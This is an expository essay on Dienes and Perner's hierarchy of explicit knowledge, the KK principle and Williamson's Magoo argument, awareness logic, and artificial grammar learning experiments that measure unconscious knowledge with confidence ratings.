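The table takes a person who sees a cat through all the stages. Each row adds one item to the rows above it.

| What becomes explicit | The representation in words | What the person can now do |
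|---|---|---|
| property | "cat" | say "cat" when asked for the first animal that comes to mind |
| individual and predication | "this is a cat" | point to the right animal when there are two |
| time and factuality | "it is a fact that this is a cat now" | distinguish this cat from one they imagine or remember |
| the representation (0) | "there is a thought that this is a cat" | consider the thought separately from the cat |
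| its accuracy (1) | "that thought is accurate" | distinguish a correct thought from a mistake |
| its acceptance (2) | "that thought is taken as accurate" | distinguish a belief from an idle thought |
| its cause (3) | "that thought came from seeing the cat" | distinguish seeing from a lucky guess |
| the knower (0s to 3s) | "I know, because I saw it, that this is a cat" | claim the knowledge as their own and give a reason |

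The rows for accuracy, acceptance and cause could come in a different order, as the teacher's thoughts show. People probably don't go through the rows one at a time. Dienes and Perner suggest that perception may directly yield the representation "I see that the word in front of me is butter", in which the fact, the attitude and the self are all explicit.

A person can see that a word is "butter" only if it is "butter" and the word helped to cause the experience. So "I see that" conveys accuracy and a proper cause, just as "bachelor" conveys being male. A child might therefore have a single internal state for seeing, as opposed to guessing, and leave the accuracy and the cause implicit in it. On this reading, someone can represent that they see or know something without separately metarepresenting all four conditions.

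The commentators Georgieff and Rossetti described a disorder that raises a problem for the last row. Some people with schizophrenia perceive their own action correctly but attribute it to someone else. For example, a patient might see that a hand is lifting a cup but feel that another person is lifting it. "I see that the cup is going up" correctly represents the patient as the knower, but the patient misrepresents who is acting.

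Perner and Dienes explain that such patients represent themselves as observers of the action, and are therefore conscious of it, but don't represent the decision to act as their own, so they experience the action as involuntary. Perner and Dienes call this an interesting separation of consciousness from volition and admit they "had not anticipated" it.

The case is compatible with most of what they say about control. Replying to another commentator, Kinoshita, who raised the example of memories that come back unbidden, they say that deliberate retrieval needs a fully explicit representation but that such a representation can also arise without deliberate retrieval, so their account allows consciousness without a sense of control. But the patients show that "the self is explicit" can mean either that the self is explicit as the holder of the knowledge or that it is explicit as part of the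 known fact, such as the fact that I am lifting the cup. The table's last row covers only the holder. The patients also represent an agent explicitly but get it wrong, rather than simply leaving it implicit.

### Why "I know" needs something known

Dienes and Perner claim that a system that explicitly represents its attitude of knowing must also explicitly represent what it knows. Knowing requires accuracy, and a representation can be accurate in the relevant sense only if its content can be true or false. "This is a cat" can be true or false because it attributes a property to something, whereas "cat" alone can't. A representation that someone knows a fact must therefore make the predication explicit. It must also make factuality explicit, because a system that can't distinguish what is real from what it merely supposes can't represent that it knows something rather than supposing it.

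The argument works for representations that attribute knowledge to a knower, but not for every internal state that varies with an attitude. Suppose the detector has a small light that comes on when its "cat" state comes from the camera and stays off when the state comes from memory. If the light has the function of indicating the source, it explicitly represents the difference between seeing and remembering. Yet the detector might still have no state for "this animal". Perner and Dienes accept something similar for factuality, where a marker can make the difference between fact and fiction explicit without attributing it to anything. One could consistently accept such markers for attitudes too, and limit the claim to systems that represent the full thought "I know that this is a cat".

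The claim also has to be restricted to a single representation, because a person can have several representations of the same fact. For example, a touch typist can say "I know where the letter R is" and hit the right key, but the state that guides the typist's fingers may not separately represent the letter, the place and the link between them. The spoken sentence has an explicit attitude, and the state that guides the fingers has implicit content. This doesn't contradict Dienes and Perner, because neither representation has both.

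### The name on the tip of the tongue

The commentators Bibby and Underwood offered a counterexample to the claim. Someone who meets a stranger can think that they know the stranger has a name but don't know what it is, so the attitude is explicit even though the name isn't.

Perner and Dienes answer that this person doesn't know the name. The thought would threaten the hierarchy only if it were knowledge of the name that left the name implicit, just as the "cat" state is knowledge that this animal is a cat but leaves the animal implicit. The person knows that there is a name, and the thought makes that fully explicit.

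The feeling of knowing is a harder case. Someone meets a woman at a party and is sure that they know her name, but it won't come to mind. Here the person may really know it. The 1999 article describes what such people represent as "I know some fact involving F". If F is the property of being this woman's name, there are two thoughts to distinguish:

- I know that "Susan" is her name.
- There is some name, and I know that it is hers.

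The person at the party has only the second thought. It explicitly represents the property, the attitude, the knower, and that something or other has the property. "Susan" isn't implicit in it, because the thought conveys that the person knows the name but not what the name is. Perner and Dienes compare it to "He knows that person's name", which anyone can believe without knowing the name.

Perner and Dienes also separate what a person knows in the long term from what is available at the moment. They illustrate the distinction with multiplication tables, which people know even while thinking about something else. If "I know her name" is about long-term knowledge, they say, the explicit representation "This person's name is Susan" exists somewhere in the mind. If it is about what is available now, the person doesn't currently know the name, and there is nothing to explain.

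The part about long-term knowledge assumes more than it needs to. The name might be stored only in the strengths of connections between neurons, with no separate states for the woman, the name and the link between them. In their reply to other commentators, Perner and Dienes treat connection strengths as representations whose content doesn't divide into reusable parts. Storing the name this way wouldn't harm their claim, because the feeling of knowing and the stored name would be separate representations, like the typist's sentence and the state that guides the typist's fingers. Restricting the claim to a single representation is enough to answer the objection, regardless of where or how the name is stored.

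The feeling of knowing can also be wrong. People are sometimes sure that they know a name and then fail to recognise it when someone tells them. We would expect such errors if the feeling is a separate representation with its own causes, not a partial view of the stored answer.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds instead that feelings about one's own knowledge can guide behaviour without being metarepresentations, a view that Langland-Hassan sets out and criticises in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*. On this view, an animal could use a feeling of certainty to decide whether to answer, without knowing that it has a mind. If this is right, the feeling of knowing might not include the thought "I know some fact involving F". People who can talk would add that thought when they describe the feeling. Bibby and Underwood's objection would then lose its force in another way, because the bare feeling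 wouldn't represent the attitude of knowing.

Langland-Hassan asks why such feelings should count as cognition about cognition if they don't represent the animal's own mental states. If the definition covered any process that monitors another, swatting a fly would count too, because the brain constantly predicts where the moving hand should be and corrects the errors.

### Do animals represent that they see, or that they don't know?

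If explicit attitude requires explicit factuality, an animal that can't represent something as a fact shouldn't be able to represent that it sees something. Nichols and Uller argued that monkeys are a counterexample, citing a 1995 experiment by Cowey and Stoerig on monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could locate lights in the affected half of their visual field. But when they had to classify what was there as a light or no light, they didn't press the "light" button for these lights. Nichols and Uller took this to show that the monkeys represent whether they have seen something, although monkeys presumably can't represent factuality.

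Perner and Dienes give two possible answers. Monkeys may be able to represent factuality after all. The main evidence against this is that even apes hardly ever seem to pretend, but autistic children also pretend less than other children, perhaps because they see no point in it, and nobody wants to say that they can't represent facts. Alternatively, the monkeys may not represent seeing. They may press the "light" button only for something shiny, and the damage may leave them able to detect a light's position but not its shininess.

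Either answer would protect the hierarchy, but the two rest on opposite assumptions about what monkeys can represent. The experiment therefore can't count as evidence for or against the hierarchy until someone finds a separate test of whether monkeys can represent factuality. How rarely monkeys pretend is a poor test of this, for the reason Perner and Dienes themselves give.

Dolphins present a similar problem because, as Mercado and Murray pointed out, they choose to escape from a task when they are uncertain. Perner and Dienes reply that uncertainty may have unpleasant physical effects, which a dolphin could avoid without representing itself as uncertain. As a better test, they propose training an animal to press different levers for events that happen with different long-run frequencies, and then seeing whether it uses the same levers for single events. These choices would work like confidence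 ratings.

Perner's later objection to experiments on animal uncertainty also applies to this test. An animal that declines a question may be judging that the question is difficult, and "this is difficult" isn't a thought about oneself. How difficult a question is does depend on who is answering, just as whether a room feels hot depends on who is in it, but "this room is hot" doesn't describe a mental state. Similarly, an animal trained on the levers might be representing that an event is likely, which is a thought about the event.

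Langland-Hassan explains that the second phase of a 2007 study by Kornell and colleagues tested whether animals used an opt-out response sensibly with new kinds of stimuli, which they had never been able to associate with opting out. Their success shows that they weren't reacting only to superficial features of the earlier stimuli, but a judgement of difficulty would explain it just as well as a judgement of uncertainty.

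Langland-Hassan thinks the experiments are still relevant, because judging difficulty may be a component of knowing that one doesn't know. A creature that already had the concept of knowledge could follow the rule that if a question is very difficult for it, it should believe that it doesn't know the answer. An animal without the concept could still judge that the question is very difficult, and would then represent something about the question but nothing about its own knowledge.

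## Does knowing a fact bring knowledge that one knows it?

A creature with the concept of knowledge could also use a rule to infer "I know that this is a cat" from "it is a fact that this is a cat". If any system that marks facts could apply this rule, the last step in Dienes and Perner's hierarchy would require almost nothing beyond marking facts.

### Answering by looking at the world

The philosopher Robert Gordon calls this kind of move an ascent routine. If someone asks whether it is raining, you look out of the window. If they ask whether you *believe* it is raining, you can look out of the window again and put "I believe that" in front of the answer, without having to inspect your own mind.

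The British philosopher Gareth Evans had made much the same observation in 1982. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, quote his example of someone who wants to know whether he thinks there will be a third world war. Evans said he would attend to the same things he would if asked whether there will be one, with his eyes "directed outward". He was writing about belief, and it is riskier to put "I know that" in front of the answer than "I believe that".

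The 1999 article mentioned that the ascent routine might make explicit factuality enough for an explicit attitude. The commentators Zelazo and Frye objected that this undermined the hierarchy. Perner and Dienes replied that being able to infer something is different from already representing it. A system can represent "this is a cat" as a fact and leave "I know" implicit until something prompts the inference. They admitted that such cases may be hard to find in people, because anyone asked whether they know the fact can draw the inference on the spot.

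### What the routine needs, and where it misfires

Das and Salow discuss two rules from the philosopher Alex Byrne:

- BEL: if p, believe that you believe that p.
- KNOW: if p, believe that you know that p.

On Byrne's definitions, a person *follows* a rule if they know that p, and only *tries to follow* it if they merely believe that p. BEL gives a true conclusion in both cases. Someone who mistakes a skunk for a cat and uses BEL concludes "I believe that this is a cat", which is true. But if they use KNOW, they conclude "I know that this is a cat", which is false. KNOW can give a false conclusion even when the person's belief is true, as when someone happens to read the right time off a stopped clock and concludes that they know the time.

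KNOW never leads from knowledge to a false belief, and neither does the logical rule that takes us from p to "p or q". The rule "if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door" is less safe, because a wiring fault could make the bell ring when nobody is there.

The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) raises a worry about circularity. If the inference starts from my knowledge that I have accepted p, then I must already know my own mind. Das and Salow avoid this by starting the inference from p itself, which is a claim about the world. They add that people can follow the rule without knowing that they do, just as speakers follow rules of grammar. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the rule can be a procedure instead of a statement.

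Other philosophers object that p is poor evidence for "I know that p", since it is often raining somewhere without my knowing it. Das and Salow accept this but think the rule is still reasonable, because the beliefs it produces are reliable when one knows the premise. They also point out that people reason this way naturally. Someone packing for a holiday might wonder whether to take an address book for writing postcards. They go through their friends, recalling that one lives here and another there, and conclude that they know where all of them live.

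The routine doesn't check where a belief came from. This may be why some people insist they know something without being able to give a reason. It is also why the routine gets the stopped clock case wrong.

Someone who knows that p may be unable to come to know that they know it. To do so, they need a concept of knowledge, which young children may lack, and some way of representing themselves. Das and Salow mention Externus, an imaginary being that has no concept of itself.

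The knowledge must also be available for inference. Das and Salow describe someone who can dial a friend's number, 617-785-6252, only by letting their fingers do it automatically. This person can't work out that the number contains two 6s or conclude that they know the number, because whatever guides their fingers doesn't supply the premise "my friend's number is 617-785-6252". The "cat" state in the naming game has the same limitation, because it doesn't attribute being a cat to anything. The routine therefore can't help with knowledge at the bottom of the hierarchy.

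Finally, the question itself can change what a person knows. Someone may remember that Germany won the 2014 World Cup but, when they consider whether they *know* it, start to doubt their memory and become too unsure to know it any more. Someone asked whether they know if 51 is prime may also work out that it is 3 × 17 and say "I know that it isn't", although they didn't know this when asked. Byrne replies that his rule starts from a belief the person already has. That answers the objection to his rule, but an experimenter who hears "I know" still can't easily tell whether the person already knew the fact or worked it out in response to the question.

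### Hintikka's principle

In 1962, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued more generally that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. He wrote K p for "one knows that p", so the principle is that if K p, then K K p. Philosophers call it the KK principle. Das and Salow prefer a weaker version, on which someone who knows that p is *in a position* to know that they know it, whether or not they have thought about it. The principle is appealing partly because it sounds odd to say "It's raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is."

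The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs Hintikka's argument. In this argument, evidence for p is conclusive if, once you have it, no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing p. If your evidence leaves open the possibility that you don't know p, further inquiry could reveal that you don't know it, which would be a reason to stop believing it. Such evidence is therefore not conclusive. So if knowledge requires conclusive evidence, anyone who knows p must have evidence that also rules out their not knowing it.

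Hintikka held that knowing a fact brings knowledge that one knows it only for a very demanding concept of knowledge. He could therefore accept that animals and small children know things in the everyday sense without knowing that they do. He also thought the demanding concept had its own problems, because evidence that makes further inquiry pointless ends discussion.

The principle looks much less plausible if knowledge depends on having the right causes, as it mainly does in Dienes and Perner's four conditions. A belief may come from a reliable process that the believer knows nothing about, and the believer may then be unable to find out that the belief is knowledge.

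### The height of a distant tree

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that even a thoughtful adult who has all the necessary concepts can know something without knowing that they know it. His argument depends on safety, the requirement that you know something only if you couldn't easily have believed it falsely.

Williamson imagines Mr Magoo, who judges the height of trees by eye. In Das and Salow's simplified version, whenever Magoo judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Suppose he is looking at a tree 100 inches tall.

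1. If he believes that it is at least 98 inches tall, he doesn't know this. He could easily have believed the same about a 95-inch tree, and would have been wrong.
2. If he believes that it is at least 95 inches tall, he does know this. The shortest tree that he could easily have judged in the same way is 95 inches tall, so he would still have been right. This is the most he can know about the tree's height.
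3. Now suppose he also believes "I know that it is at least 95 inches tall". He could easily have believed this about a 98-inch tree. But with a 98-inch tree, the most he could know is that it is at least 93 inches tall, so he would have been wrong to think that he knew.
4. His belief that he knows is therefore true but unsafe. He knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, but he doesn't know that he knows it.

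By the same reasoning, Magoo can know that he knows that the tree is at least 90 inches tall, because he would know this even if the tree were 95 inches tall. Each further level of "knows that he knows" lowers this minimum by another 5 inches, so at the twentieth level he can claim only that the tree is at least 0 inches tall.

So Magoo can know that he knows some things about the tree, even though his evidence is imprecise. The imprecision only prevents this for claims near the limit of what he can judge. For example, he could know that the tree is taller than a daisy, know that he knows it, and so on for many levels before the margin made any difference.

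Williamson argues that any condition people can gain or lose gradually raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up too slowly to notice any change within a millisecond. They can then know that they feel cold only if they still feel cold a millisecond later. If feeling cold always meant knowing that one felt cold, it would follow, one millisecond at a time, that they still feel cold at noon. The same argument applies to knowing, since people can also gain knowledge gradually, for example by walking closer to a tree.

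### Das and Salow's reply

Das and Salow reply that safety concerns only the false beliefs a person could easily have had on the same basis, where the basis is the method that produced the belief. Someone who hears a reliable doorbell knows that somebody is at the door, even if a friend might have told them so by mistake on another day.

If Magoo's belief that he knows is based on *trying to follow* KNOW, the mistake he would make about the 98-inch tree has the same basis, and Williamson is right. If his belief is based on *following* KNOW, that mistake has a different basis, because Magoo would be applying the rule to something he didn't know. Beliefs formed by following KNOW are always true, so his belief would be safe.

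Das and Salow propose deciding between these by treating all rules of inference alike. Suppose someone reads in a reliable newspaper that their team won, and infers that it won or drew. If the team had lost, a friend might easily have told them that it won, and they would have made the same inference. If the conclusion's basis were only *trying* to follow the rule, this possibility would make the conclusion unsafe. The reader would then know that the team won without knowing that it won or drew, which seems absurd.

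One could avoid this absurd result by including the source of the premise in the basis. The newspaper reader's conclusion would then be safe, since a newspaper isn't a friend. But Magoo's belief would still be unsafe, because he would judge the 98-inch tree by looking, just as he did the 100-inch one. Das and Salow exclude such alternatives by also requiring a tie between the basis of a piece of knowledge and the explanation of why the belief is true. Their defence of the KK principle depends heavily on this requirement.

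Even if they are right, Magoo can't tell the two cases apart. He would say "I know that it is at least 95 inches tall" about both trees, but he would be right about only one. In both cases he represents himself as knowing, which is what Dienes and Perner ask about. Williamson and his critics ask whether that representation is itself knowledge, so a system could represent fully explicitly that it knows something and still fail Williamson's test.

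### Knowledge and awareness

The standard logic of knowledge describes an agent by the states of the world that its information leaves open. The agent knows p if p is true in all of them. An unwelcome result is that agents know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed several logics for people and machines with limited reasoning ability. In one, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

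Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, sets out the version that the two computer scientists published in 1988. It gives the agent an awareness set in each state, which is a list of sentences. Write K p if p is true in every state that the agent's information leaves open, and A p if p is in its awareness set. Fagin and Halpern call K p implicit knowledge, and define explicit knowledge, X p, as both together:

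X p = K p and A p

The designer of the model can put any sentences in the set, including sentences about the agent's own knowledge. This makes it easy to build a model in which the agent explicitly knows p but doesn't explicitly know that it knows p.

Take the detector with two flaps, and let p be "the cat is on the left". There are two possible states: p is true in state 1 and false in state 2. The detector's sensors distinguish them, so when it is in state 1, its information leaves open only state 1. Its awareness set contains p and nothing else. We can then work out the following for state 1:

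| Sentence | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K p | true | p is true in state 1, the only state left open |
| A p | true | p is in the awareness set |
| X p | true | K p and A p are both true |
| K X p | true | X p is true in the only state left open |
| A X p | false | "X p" is not in the awareness set |
| X X p | false | A X p is false |

The failure arises because the detector lacks the sentence "I know that the cat is on the left". The evidence is perfect, so a margin for error doesn't explain it.

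Many models exclude such cases with a rule that an agent is aware of a sentence whenever it is aware of all the basic propositions in it. The only basic proposition in "X p" is p, so an agent that is aware of p is also aware of X p. If agents also know what they are aware of, and implicit knowledge obeys the KK principle, then explicit knowledge obeys it too. Schipper finds it natural that an agent who can think about a proposition can also think about knowing it. This is reasonable for the buyers and sellers in economists' models, but applying it to a bee or a two-year-old assumes an answer to the question that Dienes and Perner are asking.

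The definition of explicit knowledge may also be too broad. If we add "X p" to the detector's awareness set, X X p becomes true without any inference. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, criticise a similar shortcut. In their example, two students have learned the same theorems, and an exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. One student doesn't think of the exterior angle theorem and can't finish the proof. But the question has made this student aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees", which follows from what the student has learned. The student therefore knows the answer explicitly on Fagin and Halpern's definition.

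Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that an agent also can't distinguish two states if they differ only in things it isn't aware of. The student then can't tell the actual state from a second state in which the missing step of the proof is false, and can't tell that second state from a third in which the angle isn't 30 degrees, so the student doesn't explicitly know the answer. This change is meant for missing facts like the step in the proof, but the complaint also applies to "I know that p". A child who hears "Do you know that it's a cat?" may understand the question and still not work out that the answer is yes.

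### Two meanings of "explicit"

Dienes and Perner define "explicit" by what a system's internal states indicate. Awareness logic, which doesn't describe internal states, instead counts a proposition as explicit knowledge if the agent's information guarantees it and it is on the list of propositions the agent is aware of.

Awareness logic and Dienes and Perner's definition can classify the same knowledge differently. Kubono and Tojo describe a woman who knows what colour her phone is but isn't thinking about it because she is reading a cookbook. Awareness logic classes this knowledge as implicit. By Dienes and Perner's definition it could be explicit, if her memory has separate states for the phone and the colour and links them. Awareness logic also counts every logical consequence of what an agent knows as implicit knowledge, which Perner and Dienes reject. And because it deals only in whole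 propositions, it can't describe a state that represents the property "cat" explicitly but leaves the animal that has it implicit. Only the top of Dienes and Perner's hierarchy has a rough counterpart in the logic, since X p without X X p resembles a system that represents a fact but doesn't represent that it knows the fact.

*Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) illustrates confusion over this question with an imaginary dinner conversation among researchers from several fields. One of them mentions memory experiments in which people use information that they don't recall having seen, and concludes that these people don't know that they know it. The computer scientist answers that they may still *implicitly* know that they know. The logic allows this because whoever builds the model decides what the agent implicitly knows, but attributing such knowledge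 to the people in the experiments doesn't show that they represent their own knowledge.

### Why the step fails

Someone who knows p may fail to know that they know it because they haven't run the ascent routine. They have the concepts and can use p as a premise, but nothing has prompted them to conclude that they know p. A question is usually enough to prompt them.

Magoo runs the routine, and asking him again would only get the same answer. To get a different one, he would have to walk closer to the tree or make a weaker claim. The detector with one sentence in its awareness set has perfect evidence, but asking it a question won't help unless it can represent "I know that p", and an engineer would have to add that. A missing sentence is a much smaller problem for a person who has the concept of knowledge but isn't thinking about what they know, because they become aware of the sentence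 as soon as someone says it.

This makes it hard to test for knowledge that people have without representing it as knowledge. The economist at Belardinelli and Schipper's dinner complains that one can't test implicit knowledge by raising someone's awareness of it, because the knowledge would then no longer be implicit. Perner and Dienes face the same problem with the ascent routine. If people say "I know" when an experimenter asks, they may have represented their knowledge all along or only just inferred that they know.

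## How can an experiment show that people know without knowing that they know?

An experimenter can ask people whether they know their answers or are guessing. If the answers they call guesses are right more often than chance would predict, they can have knowledge without concluding that they know, even when asked. Dienes and Perner call such knowledge attitude-implicit, meaning that it guides what people do without their representing it as knowledge. Much of the research on it uses artificial grammar learning, the letter-string task that Reber introduced in 1967.

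### Sorting strings of letters

A grammar in these experiments is a set of rules about the order of letters. A small one might require an M, then any number of Ts, then an X or a V. It would allow MX and MTTTV but not MTXT. Experimenters use grammars with more branches and loops, so the order of the letters looks arbitrary at first.

People first memorise or copy strings that follow the grammar. The experimenter tells them only afterwards that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were, and asks them to sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that break them. Half of the new strings follow the rules, so guessing would give 50% correct. After a few minutes of study, people typically get about 65% right, depending on the grammar.

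Reber thought the participants had learned the rules. Later researchers argued that the participants had mostly learned fragments, especially which pairs of letters occurred in the strings they studied. A person might hold this knowledge as a statement, such as "T can follow M", or only in the strengths of connections in a network.

### Two things to know about a string

A person who sorts strings correctly knows something about the grammar and something about each string. Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, call the first structural knowledge and the second judgment knowledge. "An M can start a string" is structural knowledge, and "MVXVV has the same structure as the strings I studied" is judgment knowledge.

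People can represent their judgment knowledge as knowledge without doing the same for the structural knowledge behind it. Most English speakers are sure that "the big red bus" is right and "the red big bus" is wrong, but many couldn't say why. Dienes and Scott connect the possible combinations with how an answer seems to the person who gives it:

| Is the structural knowledge represented as knowledge? | Is the judgment knowledge represented as knowledge? | How the answer seems |
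|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | it rests on a rule or a remembered string |
| no | yes | an intuition: the person is confident but has no idea why |
| no | no | a guess |

Such experiments rely on the assumption that people who know the relevant rule, and know that they know it, will also know that their answer is right. This assumption could be false if a correct rule came to mind and the person had no idea where it came from.

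Reber originally relied on asking people what the rules were, which tests structural knowledge. In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two requirements for any such test. It must cover the same information that produced the person's correct answers (the information criterion), and it must be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that the person is aware of (the sensitivity criterion). Asking people to describe the rules can easily fail both. Someone who has learned letter pairs may say nothing useful when asked for rules, and may also leave out things they are unsure of or find hard to put into words.

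Confidence ratings avoid much of this if people rate each answer as they give it, because each rating concerns a specific answer and people don't need to describe anything. But the ratings measure only judgment knowledge.

### Reliable answers and represented reliability

Suppose the animal detector recognises almost all cats in daylight but only half of them at dusk. It represents this difference in reliability only if some internal state indicates the difference. An engineer with a record of the detector's mistakes could work out which answers to trust, even if the detector treated them all alike.

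When people sort the same strings several times in the grammar task, they give the same answer to some strings nearly every time and switch back and forth on others. They are more consistent on strings they tend to get right. Dienes and Perner infer that people are in different states of knowledge about different strings. This pattern alone doesn't show that people represent the difference, because a learning process can produce steadier answers when it has more evidence, even if nothing in the person registers that those answers are steadier.

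If people do represent the difference, they should be more confident when they are more likely to be right. This test works only if their knowledge varies from string to string. Suppose someone decides that all strings with a double letter break the rules, and this is right for 65% of the strings. They may be equally confident every time because they always apply the same rule. Their confidence would then be unrelated to their accuracy, even though they know what rule they are using and consider it knowledge. Dienes and Perner therefore treat the evidence about consistency as a precondition for using confidence this way.

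### Two criteria on one graph

We can plot people's confidence, c, along the bottom of a graph, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty, and the percentage of answers they get right, a, up the side. If we draw a straight line through one person's results, its equation is:

a = g + s(c − 50)

Here g is the person's accuracy on guesses, and s is the slope, or how much accuracy rises with confidence. If people judged their own accuracy perfectly, g would be 50 and s would be 1. In 1995 Dienes, Altmann, Kwan and Goode proposed two signs of attitude-implicit knowledge, which correspond to two ways of departing from this line:

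- The guessing criterion: accuracy is above chance on the answers people call guesses, so g is above 50.
- The zero-correlation criterion: confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so s is 0, although people do better than chance overall.

If the slope is zero, accuracy is the same at every level of confidence, including "guess". So someone who meets the zero-correlation criterion should also meet the guessing criterion, if they call any of their answers guesses. The reverse isn't true, because a line can start above 50 and still slope upwards.

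Suppose three people each sort 100 strings, get 65 right, and call 40 of their answers guesses and 60 confident:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses that are right | 20 of 40 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Confident answers that are right | 45 of 60 (75%) | 41 of 60 (68%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Share of right answers called confident | 69% | 63% | 60% |
| Share of wrong answers called confident | 43% | 54% | 60% |

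Anna's ratings separate what she knows from what she doesn't, so neither criterion gives any reason to think her knowledge is attitude-implicit. Ben meets the guessing criterion, but his confidence still correlates somewhat with his accuracy, so he seems to represent only some of his knowledge as knowledge. Carla meets both criteria, but Dienes and Perner point out that a lack of correlation shows only that some of the knowledge is attitude-implicit. Carla may sometimes have known and correctly thought that she knew.

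One person's results wouldn't be enough. Someone who answered by flipping a coin 40 times would have about a 13% chance of doing at least as well as Ben did on his guesses, and about a 4% chance of doing at least as well as Carla. Experimenters therefore average over many people.

### When confidence goes with accuracy

Chan applied this kind of test to grammar learning in 1992. One group memorised the strings and another searched them for rules. Those who had searched for rules were more confident when right than when wrong, while those who had memorised the strings were about equally confident in either case.

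The result doesn't always hold. In 1997 Manza and Reber used different strings, and people who had memorised them were more confident in their correct answers. In the same year Dienes and Altmann reported no relation between confidence and accuracy when people had to apply what they had learned to a different kind of item arranged by the same grammar. This may be because people hadn't seen those items in the study phase, so the items themselves couldn't seem familiar.

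The guessing criterion has held up more often. Dienes and his colleagues reported above-chance guessing in 1995. Dienes and Scott cite the same result from a 2003 study by Tunney and Shanks, which is notable because Shanks is a prominent critic of claims about unconscious knowledge.

The 1995 experiments also gave some people a second task that takes up attention, generating random numbers. This lowered their accuracy on answers they had some confidence in, but not on answers they called guesses, which suggests that the two kinds of answer depend on different processes. However, accuracy on guesses was already much closer to chance, so it had less room to fall.

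### Choosing between two grammars

In the same study, people learned two grammars and, when asked, could pick out the strings that followed just one of them. Dienes and his colleagues concluded that people can apply unconscious knowledge strategically. This conclusion seems to conflict with Dienes and Perner's claim that voluntary control requires fully explicit knowledge.

Perner and Dienes answer that people need some explicit knowledge to choose, but it doesn't have to be knowledge of the grammar. A person could recall a few strings from the first grammar and use them to activate the rest of what they learned with it. They would remember those strings explicitly even though their knowledge of the rules stayed implicit.

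The 1999 article suggested using people's speed to find out whether they rely on implicit knowledge. If they judge a string by how familiar it seems, the time they take should predict their answer. Bibby and Underwood used a simulation based on pairs of letters to argue that, with two grammars, implicit knowledge need not produce this pattern. Perner and Dienes agree, and give a simpler reason. If people check every string first against one grammar and then against the other, the total time doesn't predict the answer, because all strings get the same two checks. Speed could still be informative in an experiment with one grammar. The objection therefore removes one way of showing that people's knowledge of two grammars is implicit, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is explicit.

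In other experiments, people couldn't always keep what they had learned out of their responses. In sequence learning, people press buttons in an order that follows hidden rules. Dienes and Perner describe studies by Goschke and by Destrebecqz and Cleeremans in which people kept following the rules after being told to break them. In the grammar task, Dienes found that people sorted a string faster if the strings on either side, which they were supposed to ignore, had the same grammatical status.

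*Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?* (Fu, Dienes and Fu, 2010) compared people's control over their knowledge with what they said about it. In the first experiment, people who could control the use of their judgment knowledge also said that they had it. In the second, people had this control while claiming to have no structural knowledge. That fits Perner and Dienes's answer, because a person who knows that a certain button press would be legal can avoid pressing it, even with no idea what makes it legal. The fact that people can control their responses is therefore poor evidence that their knowledge of the underlying rules is explicit.

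### Asking what an answer is based on

Dienes and Scott tried to measure structural knowledge as well. After sorting each string, people chose one of five labels for the basis of their answer:

- Guess: the answer had no basis, and they could just as well have flipped a coin.
- Intuition: they had some confidence in the answer but no idea why it was right.
- Rules: they used a rule from the study phase that they could state if asked.
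- Memory: they remembered a string, or part of one.
- Pre-existing knowledge: they used something they had known before the experiment.

Dienes and Scott counted "guess" and "intuition" as signs that people didn't represent their structural knowledge as knowledge, and "rules" and "memory" as signs that they did, at least partly.

In the first experiment, 25 volunteers each copied strings from one of two grammars. Everyone then sorted the same 58 test strings twice. Strings that were grammatical for one group were ungrammatical for the other, so people couldn't do well just because some strings looked more regular. They got 64% right overall, and 81% of their answers were guesses or intuitions. The guesses and intuitions were right 65% of the time, compared with 76% for answers based on rules or memory.

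Their mistakes also differed. Reber had predicted that people who consciously use rules would tend to get the same string wrong twice, by applying the same wrong rule again. If people are only wavering, they should get a string wrong twice about as often as they make one error in a particular order, such as right first and wrong second. Relative to this baseline, repeated errors were more common when people cited rules or memory than when they did not. But only ten people gave enough answers of both kinds for the comparison.

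In the second experiment, 80 participants studied the strings, half by searching for rules and half by memorising. Some people in each half also called out random numbers in time with a metronome. All participants later gave each answer a label and a confidence rating. The instructions and the random numbers had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but they did affect accuracy on the answers people attributed to rules or memory. These answers were generally more than 70% correct, but only 60% correct among people who had searched for rules while calling out numbers. Guesses and intuitions stayed at around 60% correct whatever people had done during study.

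This is a good reason to take the labels seriously, because arbitrarily chosen labels shouldn't separate answers that the same conditions affect so differently. But the result is not very strong, since each group had only 20 people. Some supporting comparisons, such as the effect of the random numbers on how often people cited rules or memory, were statistically significant only because Dienes and Scott tested for an effect in the direction they predicted.

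### What people mean by "guess"

When people in the second experiment gave a confidence of 50%, they were right 57% of the time. But people may cautiously call an answer a guess when they have a slight hunch. Suppose someone's confidence is always accurate, but they say "guess" whenever it is below 60%. If their confidence on those answers is spread evenly between 50% and 60%, they will get 55% of their "guesses" right. They would then meet the guessing criterion even though they represent their own reliability perfectly.

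Dienes and Scott defined "guess" as an answer with no basis at all, but people gave the answers they labelled guesses an average confidence of 56%. Dienes and Scott suggest that some people may have used the word in its looser everyday sense, or that people's thoughts about their own knowledge may change from moment to moment.

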